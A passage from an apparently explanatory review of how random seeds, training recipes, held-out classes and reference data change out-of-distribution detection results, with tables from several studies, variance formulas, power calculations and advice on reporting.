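| Third | 92.9 | 76.6 (73.7) | 70.1 (67.3) | 88.9 (88.4) |

The logit scores changed most in this experiment. Szyc and colleagues trained each version once, so the seed may account for part of the differences. But the maximum logit varied by less than 5 points over ten seeds in the first experiment, and it varies by 19 points here.

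Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, had even larger effects, though it also changed accuracy. With MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, energy had an AUROC of 29.1% against SVHN, so it usually scored house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. MSP reached 88.6% on the same network. The MixUp result agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' findings on blended images. With affine augmentation, which shifts, rotates and rescales images, energy reached 92.0%. Each augmentation had only one run.

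### When logit scores are the unstable ones

Szyc and colleagues conclude that feature-based scores vary much more between seeds than logit scores do. Their ResNet results support this, but several of their other results don't. They also trained ten MobileNets, a smaller type of network, on CIFAR-100. Against SVHN, energy, a logit score, had an AUROC of 82.9 ± 4.8%, with a range of 18 points. Cosine LOF, a feature-based score, varied less, at 82.7 ± 3.5%. Nearest neighbours, also feature-based, still varied most, at 65.2 ± 7.6%.

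Logit scores became the least stable when the MobileNets' data split was redrawn. MSP's AUROC was 82.6 ± 7.8% against SVHN and 81.4 ± 7.8% against CIFAR-10, while the nearest-neighbour score had standard deviations of 4.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. The CIFAR-10 result is odd because MSP had stayed at 76.5 ± 0.4% over ten seeds with the official split. Given the new runs' mean, standard deviation and range (18.1 points), at least one must have exceeded 85%. Seven runs near 76% and three near 94% would fit these figures, for example. A few exceptional runs may therefore have caused most of the spread, and the paper doesn't explain them.

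The text experiment is a clearer counterexample. Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news items into world, sports and business, and used science and technology items as OOD data. Accuracy across eight seeds was 97.5 ± 0.1%.

| Score | AUROC | Range | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.1 ± 11.8 | 35.7 | 65.6 ± 7.3 |
| Maximum logit | 72.6 ± 7.5 | 23.2 | 67.0 ± 5.1 |
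| Energy | 72.5 ± 7.5 | 23.2 | 67.1 ± 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.2 ± 5.2 | 14.8 | 73.9 ± 4.2 |
| LOF, cosine | 78.1 ± 3.3 | 11.2 | 73.4 ± 2.9 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 77.8 ± 3.2 | 11.0 | 72.8 ± 2.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 8.3 | 73.2 ± 2.1 |

The order is almost the reverse of that for the ResNets. MSP varies most here, though it was the steadiest score for the ResNets against SVHN, and Mahalanobis distance varies least. Eight runs are enough to distinguish the standard deviations of these two scores. If the results vary normally, the 95% confidence intervals are 7.8 to 24 points for MSP and 1.7 to 5.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

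This instability is more surprising because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, whereas the ResNets started from random ones. It also affects only part of MSP's ranking, since the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95% varied little (16.9 ± 2.1%). One possible cause of the instability is saturation. A classifier this accurate gives many inputs an MSP extremely close to 1, so tiny differences between networks could reorder a large part of the test set. Szyc and colleagues didn't test this.

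### Five networks trained on ImageNet

The other large study, by Fang and colleagues, included five ImageNet DenseNets of nearly equal accuracy, tested on iNaturalist. RankFeat's FPR95 varied widely across these models, as mentioned earlier, but MSP's AUROC varied only from 86.2% to 87.3%, and energy's from 87.6% to 89.8%.

The different metrics exaggerate the contrast between RankFeat and MSP. RankFeat's AUROC varied by 8.7 points, while its FPR95 varied by 38. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, so if many OOD scores lie near it, a small shift moves many images across. MSP's FPR95 varied by 5.3 points and energy's by 8.1, so RankFeat was still by far the least stable of the three. Whether RankFeat did better than energy depended on the seed. On the fourth network, RankFeat accepted 84.7% of the iNaturalist images and energy 53.3%, but on the fifth, RankFeat accepted 46.6% and energy 60.9%.

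A similar pattern appeared in other ImageNet networks. Across five ResNet-50s, the standard deviation of AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.5 points for MSP and 11.5 for RankFeat. Across three transformers, it was 0.4 for MSP and 3.1 for RankFeat. Mahalanobis distance also varied widely, with AUROC on Textures ranging from 58.3% to 75.5% across the DenseNets and from 67.5% to 88.2% across the ResNets.

The most extreme case comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. On iSUN, a set of scene photographs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.6% with one network and 44.9% with another. The same detector reached 96.3% on SVHN with the second network, so that network wasn't bad in general. Some of the spread on iSUN may come from the choice of images used to fit the detector, rather than from retraining. Their version combines several layers, using weights from a regression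 on about 500 randomly chosen images and altered copies of them.

### The loss-landscape explanation

Fang and colleagues explain the instability using the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the network's weights. Training ends in one of many low-loss regions, depending on the seed. The loss on ID data is low in all of them, but training does not minimize the loss on OOD data. When Fang and colleagues plotted the OOD loss around three trained networks, it differed strongly between them.

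This account fits the equal accuracies and unequal OOD results, but it describes the pattern more than it explains it. An image from a new class has no correct label, so its loss depends on an arbitrary choice of target. The size of that loss also doesn't determine how a detector ranks OOD images against ID ones. Finally, the account doesn't explain why RankFeat varies far more than MSP on the same five networks.

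### Averaging several networks

Their remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. For N networks, they compute

h_ens = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

where h_i is the logits or features from network i, and usually apply the detector to the average. Averaging logits can help because networks tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones. Suppose two networks both give a cat logits of (8, 0, 0). The average is the same, and its log-sum-exp is 8.0. If they give an unfamiliar image (8, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0), the average is (4, 4, 0). Its log-sum-exp is only 4.7, and the MSP drops from 0.999 to 0.50. Each network alone would have been confident, and only their disagreement reveals the problem.

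The table shows the DenseNet results on iNaturalist, in percent. For ensembles of two to four, Fang and colleagues drew the members at random from the five networks and repeated the draw three times.

| Networks | MSP, AUROC | Energy, AUROC | RankFeat, AUROC | RankFeat, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99 ± 0.45 | 89.05 ± 0.95 | 84.15 ± 3.34 | 63.06 ± 13.98 |
| 2 | 88.29 ± 0.24 | 90.85 ± 0.46 | 89.67 ± 2.61 | 49.18 ± 13.04 |
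| 3 | 88.75 ± 0.19 | 91.52 ± 0.28 | 90.96 ± 1.93 | 45.78 ± 10.18 |
| 4 | 88.94 ± 0.11 | 91.64 ± 0.20 | 91.82 ± 0.99 | 40.92 ± 5.41 |

The higher means are good evidence that averaging helps on this test. The smaller standard deviations are weaker evidence, because all the ensembles reuse the same five networks. Any two ensembles of four networks share three of them. Only one ensemble of five is possible, so the measured spread would be zero for any detector.

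A standard result from sampling theory shows how much this matters. If an ensemble's AUROC varies like the average AUROC of its members, and σ is the standard deviation for single networks, then ensembles of k networks drawn from a pool of N have a standard deviation of

σ · √((1/k) · (1 − k/N))

For k = 4 and N = 5, this gives 0.10 points for MSP and 0.21 for energy, almost exactly the values in the table. Ensembles of four newly trained networks would vary by σ/√k, or 0.23 and 0.48 points, so the reported spread is probably less than half of what users should expect when they train a new ensemble. Averaging four networks would still roughly halve the spread of a single network.

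Fang and colleagues also prove that ensembles help, but for a different quantity, the gap in accuracy between ID and shifted data for linear classifiers. The proof assumes that the classifiers' weight vectors have similar lengths and nearly the same direction. Classifiers that similar would make nearly the same predictions, so averaging them could gain little. The experiments are much better evidence that ensembles help. In one, ensembles of separately trained networks detected OOD images better than ensembles made by slightly perturbing the weights of a single network.

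Averaging features is less clearly justified than averaging logits, because a given logit stands for the same class in every network while a given feature can respond to different patterns. Averaging the features of eight CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance against SVHN from 93.6% to 99.1%. But it lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC on LSUN scenes from 93.8% to 91.1%, and the share of those images accepted as in-distribution rose from 40% to 57%.

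One larger network can also beat an ensemble. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, MSP had an average AUROC of 93.9% on a Wide ResNet, compared with 88.5% on an averaged ensemble of three ResNet-18s, which together have about as many parameters.

### Smaller spreads in 2026

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports much steadier results for a detector built on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from normalised features in two layers. A small extra network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, SVHN images and Gaussian noise, then combines this distance with two other measures of uncertainty.

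Ray repeated the whole procedure with five seeds, so the classifier, the distance and the extra network all changed. The average AUROC over three OOD sets was 0.9337 ± 0.0085, with individual runs between 0.9209 and 0.9448. The standard deviations on the separate sets were 0.0134 for SVHN, 0.0039 for selected CIFAR-100 classes and 0.0213 for noise. The average looks steadier than two of its three parts because a bad result on one set can coincide with a good one on another. If the three sets varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of

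√(0.0134² + 0.0039² + 0.0213²) / 3 ≈ 0.0085

which is the reported value.

The extra network was trained on the same kinds of image as two of the three tests. Results on those two tests varied more across seeds than results on CIFAR-100, so there is little sign that this training steadied the results by adapting the detector to each new classifier.

The paper's main claim concerns CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their centre. Removing it raised the average AUROC by 0.0117, from 0.9366 to 0.9483, but that comparison used one seed. The five-seed experiment covered only the version with CenterLoss, and its best run came within 0.0035 of the version without it. If both versions vary equally and independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, as large as the gain. Ray expects the version without CenterLoss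 to be stable too because it has the same architecture. Even if it is, one run of each version isn't enough to show that CenterLoss does harm.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) also reports little variation across seeds, but its seeds probably control something other than training. DUO uses a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and the detector needs no training of its own. It combines the model's reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the input. The seed can still affect the noise added to each image, the directions of the small changes, and the random choice of images for calibration and testing.

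In the main test, DUO's AUROC averaged 0.897 over twelve pairs of datasets. The average ranged only from 0.892 to 0.901 across different settings of the sensitivity measure, and Javid and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as similarly small. This suggests that results are stable with the same diffusion model, but it doesn't show what would happen with a newly trained one. The average again hides variation among the pairs. Each test has only 500 ID and 500 OOD images, and for the hardest within-CIFAR pair, with an AUROC of 0.657, redrawing the images would alone give a standard error of about 0.017.

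### Why the studies disagree

The largest disagreement is over nearest neighbours when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN is the OOD data. The table shows AUROC in percent over ten runs for each group of networks.

| Networks | Features | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyc and colleagues, ResNet, new seeds | about 2,000 | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 76.8 ± 14.9 |
| Szyc and colleagues, ResNet, new data splits | about 2,000 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | 86.3 ± 2.8 | 86.7 ± 3.1 |
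| Fang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 512 | 86.5 ± 2.5 | 84.5 ± 3.5 | 92.2 ± 1.8 |
| Fang and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 640 | 93.9 ± 1.4 | 95.8 ± 1.8 | 96.5 ± 0.6 |

Chance can't explain the gap. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the nearest-neighbour standard deviation is about 10 to 27 points in the first row and 1.3 to 3.4 in the third, again assuming a normal distribution. The type of score can't fully explain it either, because nearest neighbours varied most of the three scores in the first two rows and least in the last two. OpenOOD v1.5 reports a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points for the nearest-neighbour score across three ResNet-18s, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' results, but it reports this only for averages over several OOD sets.

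Szyc and colleagues suggest that the number of features causes the spread. Their ResNets produce about 2,000 features per image, and they consider 5,000 training images per class too few to model the distribution of that many features reliably. The networks with fewer features in the table are indeed more stable. But the second row has the same architecture, the same number of features and about as many images per class as the first, and its spread is almost five times smaller. Redrawing the data should, if anything, add variation. A large number of features may contribute to the spread, but it can't fully explain it.

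The training recipe is a more promising explanation. Accuracy was 94.4% in the second row and 92.7% in the first, a difference of about six standard deviations, so either the official test images are harder than average or something else about the training differed. In the augmentation experiment, the two most accurate ResNets also had the highest nearest-neighbour AUROCs, 92.7% and 91.5%, while one with an accuracy of 89.3% had an AUROC of only 61.2%. The instability may therefore be specific to recipes that leave the features poorly organised. Testing this would require varying the recipe and the seed together, which neither study did.

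The spread across seeds also depends on the OOD data. With Szyc and colleagues' MobileNets, energy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points against SVHN and 0.6 against CIFAR-10. With Fang and colleagues' ResNet-18s, the standard deviation for nearest neighbours was 1.8 points against SVHN and 0.2 against the scenes of Places365. Ray's results on CIFAR-100 also varied less than those on SVHN. But near shifts do not always give steadier results than far ones. The held-out news topic, which comes from the same collection as the training texts, gave some of the largest spreads.

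Variety within the OOD set may explain more of the variation across seeds than closeness does. If the set contains G equally common kinds of image, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind. If each of these varies independently with standard deviation s, the average has a standard deviation of s/√G. SVHN contains only house numbers, so a network that happens to place digits close to the features of one class will get most of the test wrong. CIFAR-100 and Places365 contain a hundred or more kinds of image, so the deviations in their AUROCs can partly cancel. An OOD set made up of a single news topic would behave more like SVHN. This idea is untested, and the iSUN results count against it, since Mahalanobis distance was very unstable there despite the variety of scenes.

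### Choosing the best run

Variation between runs also makes it easy to report an unusually good one. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 better. For RankFeat on iNaturalist, 1.16 standard deviations is 16 points of FPR95, and the best of Fang and colleagues' five DenseNets was 16.5 points better than their mean. None of that gain is due to the method, so someone who retrains the network with a new seed should expect to lose it.

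A network chosen for its results on one OOD set can also do poorly on another. With energy as the detector, the fifth DenseNet was the best of the five on Textures, where it accepted 49.9% of the images. On iNaturalist it was the worst, accepting 60.9%, while the other four accepted between 52.9% and 56.2%. With RankFeat, the same network was the best on both sets, so whether a choice carries over depends on the detector as well as the shift.

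Szyc and colleagues recommend training the model several times, reporting confidence intervals instead of single figures, and describing the training in full. They acknowledge that the computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. Fang and colleagues' training times varied widely. One DenseNet took 61 hours on four data-centre GPUs, but a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 took 46 minutes on a single consumer card, so ten of them need less than eight hours. Fang and colleagues have published their trained networks, so anyone with a new post-hoc score can test it on five ImageNet DenseNets and five ResNet-50s without training them.

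## Measuring how much each source of variation contributes

Szyc and colleagues' advice to train a model several times doesn't specify how many runs are enough or what should change between them. Both depend on how much each source of variation contributes. When sources are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the largest source dominates. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 3 points across choices of held-out classes and 1 point across seeds. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 points, and removing all the seed variation would only reduce it to 3.

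### A thousand open-set simulations

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked how often repeating a typical five-run experiment would change which method ranked first. They compared five methods on ResNet-18 networks: MSP, MSP with a temperature, ODIN, OpenMax and Monte Carlo dropout. OpenMax adds an "other" class based on distances between logits, and Monte Carlo dropout averages several passes with random units switched off.

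For each dataset of colour images, they ran 1,000 open-set simulations, each with its own choice of held-out classes and seed. They then drew five results per method from this pool, averaged them and recorded which method ranked first. They repeated this 10,000 times.

ODIN had the highest win rate in most cases, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset and metric. The winner was even less certain for AUPRC. On TinyImageNet, with OOD as the positive class, each of the five methods, including plain MSP, won more than 15% of the time.

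Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations it took before a difference in AUROC became statistically significant. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here x̄ is a method's average, s is its standard deviation and N is the number of runs. Five methods make ten pairs on every dataset, but only six pairs differed significantly at the 5% level with five or fewer simulations. Some pairs did not reach significance even with 1,000 simulations.

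Methods that remain tied after 1,000 runs are probably equally good for practical purposes. With that many runs per method, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one eighth of a standard deviation. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 3 points across simulations, that gap is less than 0.4 points. Five runs are too few to conclude that one method is better.

The count of six may even be too high. If someone tests after every new run and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another opportunity for a false positive, so the false positive rate rises above 5%. On the other hand, the procedure seems to draw the five results separately for each method, so one method may get easier held-out classes than another. Running all five methods on the same splits would make the winner more stable.

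### Held-out classes and seeds

In these simulations, the held-out classes and the seed change together, so the results can't show which matters more. Kirchheim and colleagues separated them in a smaller test with MSP on MNIST, training with 100 seeds for each of five fixed choices of held-out digits. AUROC differed between the choices, but it also varied considerably across seeds for a single choice. They plotted the distributions but didn't calculate how much each source contributed to the variation. The seed also determined which images were used for training and testing, so its effect includes more than the initial weights and data order.

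The distinction matters for how to spend a training budget. With k choices of held-out classes and m seeds for each, the average AUROC has a variance of

σ_class²/k + σ_seed²/(k · m)

With the standard deviations above, 3 points across class choices and 1 point across seeds, the average over five class choices with one seed each has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Using 20 seeds for each choice takes 100 runs but lowers this only to 1.35. Spending the same 100 runs on 100 different class choices lowers it to 0.32. CIFAR-10 has enough choices for this, since there are 210 ways to hold out four of its ten classes.

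Cross-validation varies the data using fewer resources. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) divides the ID images into equal parts that each contain every class, and divides the OOD data by class. Each round tests on one ID part and one OOD part, so a method that trains on outliers never sees the OOD classes used in that round's test.

To check the procedure, they first identified which methods differed significantly in a reference experiment, then tested whether cross-validation found the same differences. Agreement reached 9.86 on a scale where 10 means identical conclusions. This is encouraging for the datasets they tried, but the cross-validation rounds are not independent. With five parts, any two rounds share three quarters of their training images, so the spread between rounds can understate how much results would vary with a new collection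 of images.

### Variance shares for 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues measured several sources of variation at once in an experiment with 56 ResNet-50s, 21 scores and eight OOD sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic. They used analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in AUROC into parts for each factor and for combinations of factors.

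| Source of variation | Share of AUROC variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Pairing of recipe and score | 21.1% |
| Recipe | 9.7% |
| Combination of recipe, score and category | 8.7% |
| Score | 7.1% |
| Pairing of score and category | 5.3% |
| Pairing of recipe and category | 3.4% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

The second row is the interaction between score and recipe. Suppose score A gets 90% with one recipe and 80% with another, while score B gets 80% and 90%. Both scores and both recipes average 85%, so all the variation comes from how they are paired. In the real data, the pairing explains about three times as much variation as the choice of score, so a score's average performance is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular network.

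*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports AUROCs for the energy score from 52.5% to 90.4% across 11 ImageNet networks, which also differ in architecture.

These shares come from one experiment and depend on what it included. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, the share for OOD category fell from 34% to about 7%, and the share for the pairing rose to about a third. A different selection of training recipes would also give different shares. Fifteen of the 56 networks come from one family, adversarial training, which trains on images altered to cause errors.

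### Recipe and seed in the same column

The 56 networks are public downloads, and Krumpl and colleagues list no recipe with two independently trained copies. Two entries come close to this, the standard ResNet-50 and a network trained adversarially with the size of the alterations set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Their average AUROCs are 89.07% and 88.90%, but each figure averages over 21 scores and eight OOD sets, so large differences for single scores could cancel out. Another two entries have the same accuracy and calibration error, and AUROCs of 88.35% and 88.34%, so they look like the same network listed under two names.

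The remainder in the table doesn't measure the effect of the seed either. The published test statistics imply that it has 4,704 degrees of freedom, or 56 × 21 × (8 − 4), which is the number expected if the remainder consists of differences between OOD sets in the same category, such as the two near-OOD sets. Any effect of the seed is therefore included in the rows that involve the recipe. If a new seed lowers one score but not the others, the analysis attributes the change to the pairing of recipe and score.

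This design can't show how much of the 21% is due to the seed. The seed's share probably differs between scores, since retraining with new seeds on ImageNet changed the results for Mahalanobis distance far more than those for MSP. A large gap between two recipes is therefore good evidence of a real difference when the score is MSP, but much weaker evidence when it is Mahalanobis distance.

Krumpl and colleagues also rank the scores on each network. SCALE has the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), and GRAM averages 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). SCALE, ASH and ReAct do best, or nearly so, on the standard training recipe, which is probably the one their inventors used. GRAM is more consistent, losing an average of only 1.7 points when the recipe changes. For a network trained with an unusual recipe, that consistency may matter more than SCALE's slightly better average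 rank.

### Correctly and incorrectly classified images

The ID images are another source of variation. Averaged over the 56 networks, MSP separates OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. The nearest-neighbour score gets 89.1% for correctly classified images and 84.0% for misclassified ones, and GRAM gets 89.7% for both.

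As in the full-spectrum test, the overall AUROC is the average of the two parts, weighted by each group's share of the ID images. At 76% accuracy, this average is 85.2% for MSP. If the two parts stay the same, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.23 points to MSP's AUROC and almost nothing to GRAM's. A new training method can therefore appear to improve OOD detection slightly just by making fewer mistakes on ID images. However, accuracy can't be the main reason AUROC varies between seeds, because a typical difference of 0.3 points in accuracy between seeds would change MSP's AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

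### Resampling a detector's reference data

Even with a fixed network, a distance-based detector's scores depend on which training images are used to compute the class means. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, derive how much a score would change with a different sample of these images. Their detector measures the distance from an image's features h to the nearest class mean μ_c. It also adds a penalty for images unusually close to the overall mean. The derivation below omits this penalty, which is zero for most images.

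Let r be the distance from h to μ_c, and u the direction from μ_c to h, as a vector of length 1. If the class has n_c reference images and its features have covariance C_c, a new sample moves the mean by a random amount:

μ_c* = μ_c + ξ/√n_c

where ξ has covariance C_c. Only movement along u changes the distance noticeably. At a distance of 10, moving the mean by 0.2 directly towards the image shortens the distance to 9.8, but moving it 0.2 sideways lengthens it only to 10.002. To a good approximation, the new distance is therefore

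‖h − μ_c*‖ ≈ r − (u · ξ)/√n_c

The variance of u · ξ is uᵀC_c u, the variance of the class's features along the direction u. Writing σ_c(u) for its square root gives

standard deviation of the score ≈ σ_c(u) / √n_c

If a class has a spread of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with 400 reference images the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 for an image in the first direction and 0.05 for one in the second. With 25 reference images, the standard deviations rise to 0.8 and 0.2.

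Lee and Kang checked the formula, including the penalty, by resampling the reference images 200 times. The squared correlation between the predicted and measured values was between 0.82 and 0.97 on four datasets, with no constants fitted. The predictions depended heavily on the number of images per class on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin lesion images with 80 to 4,693 reference images per class. Replacing each count with the average lowered the squared correlation from 0.92 to 0.28. On ImageNet, they fitted the same classes with 400 images and with 50. The formula predicts that the standard deviation will be √8, or 2.83, times as large with 50 images, and the median ratio was 2.73.

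### Why high scores go with stable verdicts

Lee and Kang found that verdicts with higher OOD scores tended to change less with new reference data. This held for nine of 11 scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including MSP, energy, ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance. People often treat a high OOD score as a sign that the system is uncertain and send such inputs to a human, but these results suggest that, for those nine scores, the highest-scoring inputs are usually not the ones whose verdicts depend most on the reference data.

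This happens because a class's features vary a lot in a few directions and little in the many others. An ID image usually differs from its class mean along the high-variance directions, while a far-OOD image differs in many directions, most of which have low variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 16 and 15 others have a variance of 1. If 60% of an ID image's squared distance lies along the first direction, the variance along u is 0.6 · 16 + 0.4 · 1 = 10. For an OOD image with its distance spread evenly over all 16 directions, it is (16 + 15)/16 ≈ 1.9. The OOD image's score therefore varies less than half as much, even though the image may be much further away.

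Logit scores show the same pattern because a logit also reflects distances to the classes. Only two of the 11 scores changed in the right direction, and both measure how spread out the neighbouring training images are.

The practical effect depends on the data. Lee and Kang set aside the inputs with the highest scores and measured the average instability of the verdicts on the rest. Compared with setting aside inputs at random, using Mahalanobis distance left the remaining verdicts 3.2% less stable on ImageNet and 13.1% less stable on DermaMNIST. Using MSP left them 1.9% less stable on ImageNet but 6.8% more stable on DermaMNIST. Rare lesions have few reference images, so their verdicts are unstable, and MSP also tends to give these lesions low confidence.

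There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Lee and Kang measured the instability of their own distance score and compared the other scores with it, so the result doesn't show how much MSP or energy would change. A verdict also flips only if the score crosses the threshold, which depends on the margin. They approximate the probability of a flip as

Φ(−|s − λ| / T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, λ the threshold and T the standard deviation of the score. With a margin of 0.3, a T of 0.2 gives a 7% chance of a flip and a T of 0.05 gives practically none. Someone looking for fragile verdicts should therefore pick the inputs with the smallest margin relative to T, which are seldom those with the highest scores.

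Their ten seeds change the reference images, the test inputs and the resampling, but never the network. For a score s and a network f, the total variance is

Var(s) = average over f of Var(s | f) + variance over f of the average score given f

The formula with √n_c describes the first term for one network. More reference images shrink that term but not the second, which comes from retraining, so the results of a detector with a million reference images could still vary widely from one trained network to the next.

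### Detector seeds and network seeds

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both terms for a detector that has random components itself. The method trains small networks on a classifier's features and compares each with an untrained copy. In-distribution images activate the parts that training has changed, so the trained and untrained networks respond differently, while OOD images tend to produce similar responses from both.

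They ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark with five detector seeds on each of three classifiers. The average AUROC for each detector seed was between 94.02% and 94.17%. They report a standard deviation of 0.05 points for the detector seed and 0.53 for the classifier, and conclude that the detector's randomness is negligible.

Comparing 0.05 with 0.53 exaggerates the difference, because 0.05 is the spread of averages over three classifiers and six OOD sets, whereas 0.53 is the typical spread between single classifiers on one OOD set. If a detector seed affects each classifier independently, its standard deviation on one classifier is √3 times as large, or 0.09. If its effects on the six OOD sets are also independent, its standard deviation on one set is larger by another factor of √6, or 0.21. The detector seed then adds between 3% and 16% as much variance as the classifier does, depending on how independent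 its effects on the OOD sets are. Canevaro and colleagues are right that retraining the classifier matters more, and repeating only the detector would have missed most of the variation.

Papers rarely say which parts of the pipeline they repeated for each seed. *TRACE* (2026), on detecting unsafe text from language models, is an exception. It reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points of AUROC over three seeds and explains that all three reuse one trained representation, so the figure leaves out any variation from retraining it.

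### How many runs a one-point gap needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to plan such experiments for reinforcement learning, where results also vary widely between seeds. The researcher chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the acceptable risks of two errors. One is to announce a difference that doesn't exist. The other is to miss a real one, and the probability of avoiding this is the test's *power*. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs for each is approximately

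N = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. For a gap of one point and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives 35.3, so each method needs about 36 independent runs.

With five runs per method, the test has only about 15% power, and the worse method has the higher average about one time in seven. A significant result would also overstate the gap. The standard error of the gap is 0.95 points, so the measured gap has to reach about 2.2 points to be significant, more than twice its true size.

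Colas and colleagues got a false positive in practice when they compared two algorithms that performed equally well, using five seeds each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a second test, which resamples the results, also found a difference.

The required number of runs, N, grows with the square of the assumed standard deviation. For the DUO detector, Javid and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds of 0.04 points with the face collection CelebA as ID data, 0.44 with CIFAR-10 and 1.72 with CIFAR-100. A standard deviation of 1.72 would require about 47 runs per method, and one of 0.44 only a handful. Retraining DUO's frozen diffusion model could add more variation. A small pilot study also gives an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate comes from three runs, its 95% confidence interval implies that the required number could be anything from a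 quarter of the calculated one to nearly 40 times as many.

Comparing many methods further increases the number of runs needed. Someone who tests 20 new scores against MSP at the 5% level should expect about one false positive if none of them is better. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the example would need about 67 runs per method instead of 36.

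### Scoring both methods on the same networks

Post-hoc detectors don't need separate networks. If both methods score the same ones, the researcher can subtract their AUROCs network by network and test whether the average difference is zero. The difference has a variance of

σ_diff² = 2σ² · (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' results across networks. If both do well on the same networks, ρ is high and most of the variation cancels. The table continues the example, with a small allowance for having to estimate σ_diff from few runs.

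| Correlation ρ | σ_diff, in points | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | about 37 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | about 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | about 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | about 5 |

Training separate networks for each method would take 72 in total, so testing both methods on the same networks halves the training even when their results are uncorrelated. Pairing also makes energy's tiny lead over the maximum logit on Szyc and colleagues' ten networks convincing, because energy led on all ten. If the two were equally likely to lead on each network, one of them would lead on all ten in only one of 512 experiments on average.

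The correlation can also be low or negative, as the opposite results for RankFeat and energy on Fang and colleagues' DenseNets suggest. Testing two such scores on the same networks gives little or no statistical advantage, though it still means training fewer networks. Methods that change the training can't be tested on the same networks, but they can be tested with the same held-out classes and test images, which removes that part of the variation.

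Five paired runs also limit which tests are useful. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, notes that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five seeds, however consistent the results. This minimum is 2/2⁵, the probability that five fair coins all land the same way.

The benchmark also shows that conclusions can differ depending on whether one measures test-set error or variation between seeds. For one detector, a change in training lowered the measured rate by 0.071 on average. The confidence interval from resampling the test examples excluded zero, but the paired t-test over seeds gave a p-value of 0.13. The effect is probably real for those five trained models, but there is only weak evidence that it would recur with new seeds.

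### What a sound report contains

A reader who wants to know whether a result will hold for another training run needs the following information:

- what the seed changes, and whether each run retrains the network or only refits the detector;
- the number of independently trained networks, and the result for each one on each OOD set;
- whether a "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error, since with five runs the first is 2.2 times the second;
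- for two methods on the same networks, the average difference with a confidence interval;
- the number of methods and settings compared, and how the researchers chose the settings and the stopping point;
- the classifier's accuracy, and whether misclassified ID images count in the AUROC;
- the error from the finite test set, separately from the spread between runs.

Results on individual OOD sets matter because averaging over sets can hide how much they vary. A good example is *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), which averages results over 47 datasets and five seeds and reports both the spread of the overall average and the typical spread on one dataset. It then compares methods by their ranks on each dataset, so a few datasets with large differences between methods don't dominate the comparison.

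A fixed number of networks also has to cover more than one recipe, because scores and recipes interact strongly. Twenty networks could come from four recipes with five seeds each. Differences within a recipe would then measure the effect of the seed, and differences between recipes, after allowing for the seed, would measure the effect of the recipe. Krumpl and colleagues have many recipes without repeats, while the retraining studies mostly repeat a single recipe. Four recipes are too few to represent all the ways of training a network, but they would be enough to reveal a score that works only with the standard recipe.

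## Theory and constructed cases of failure

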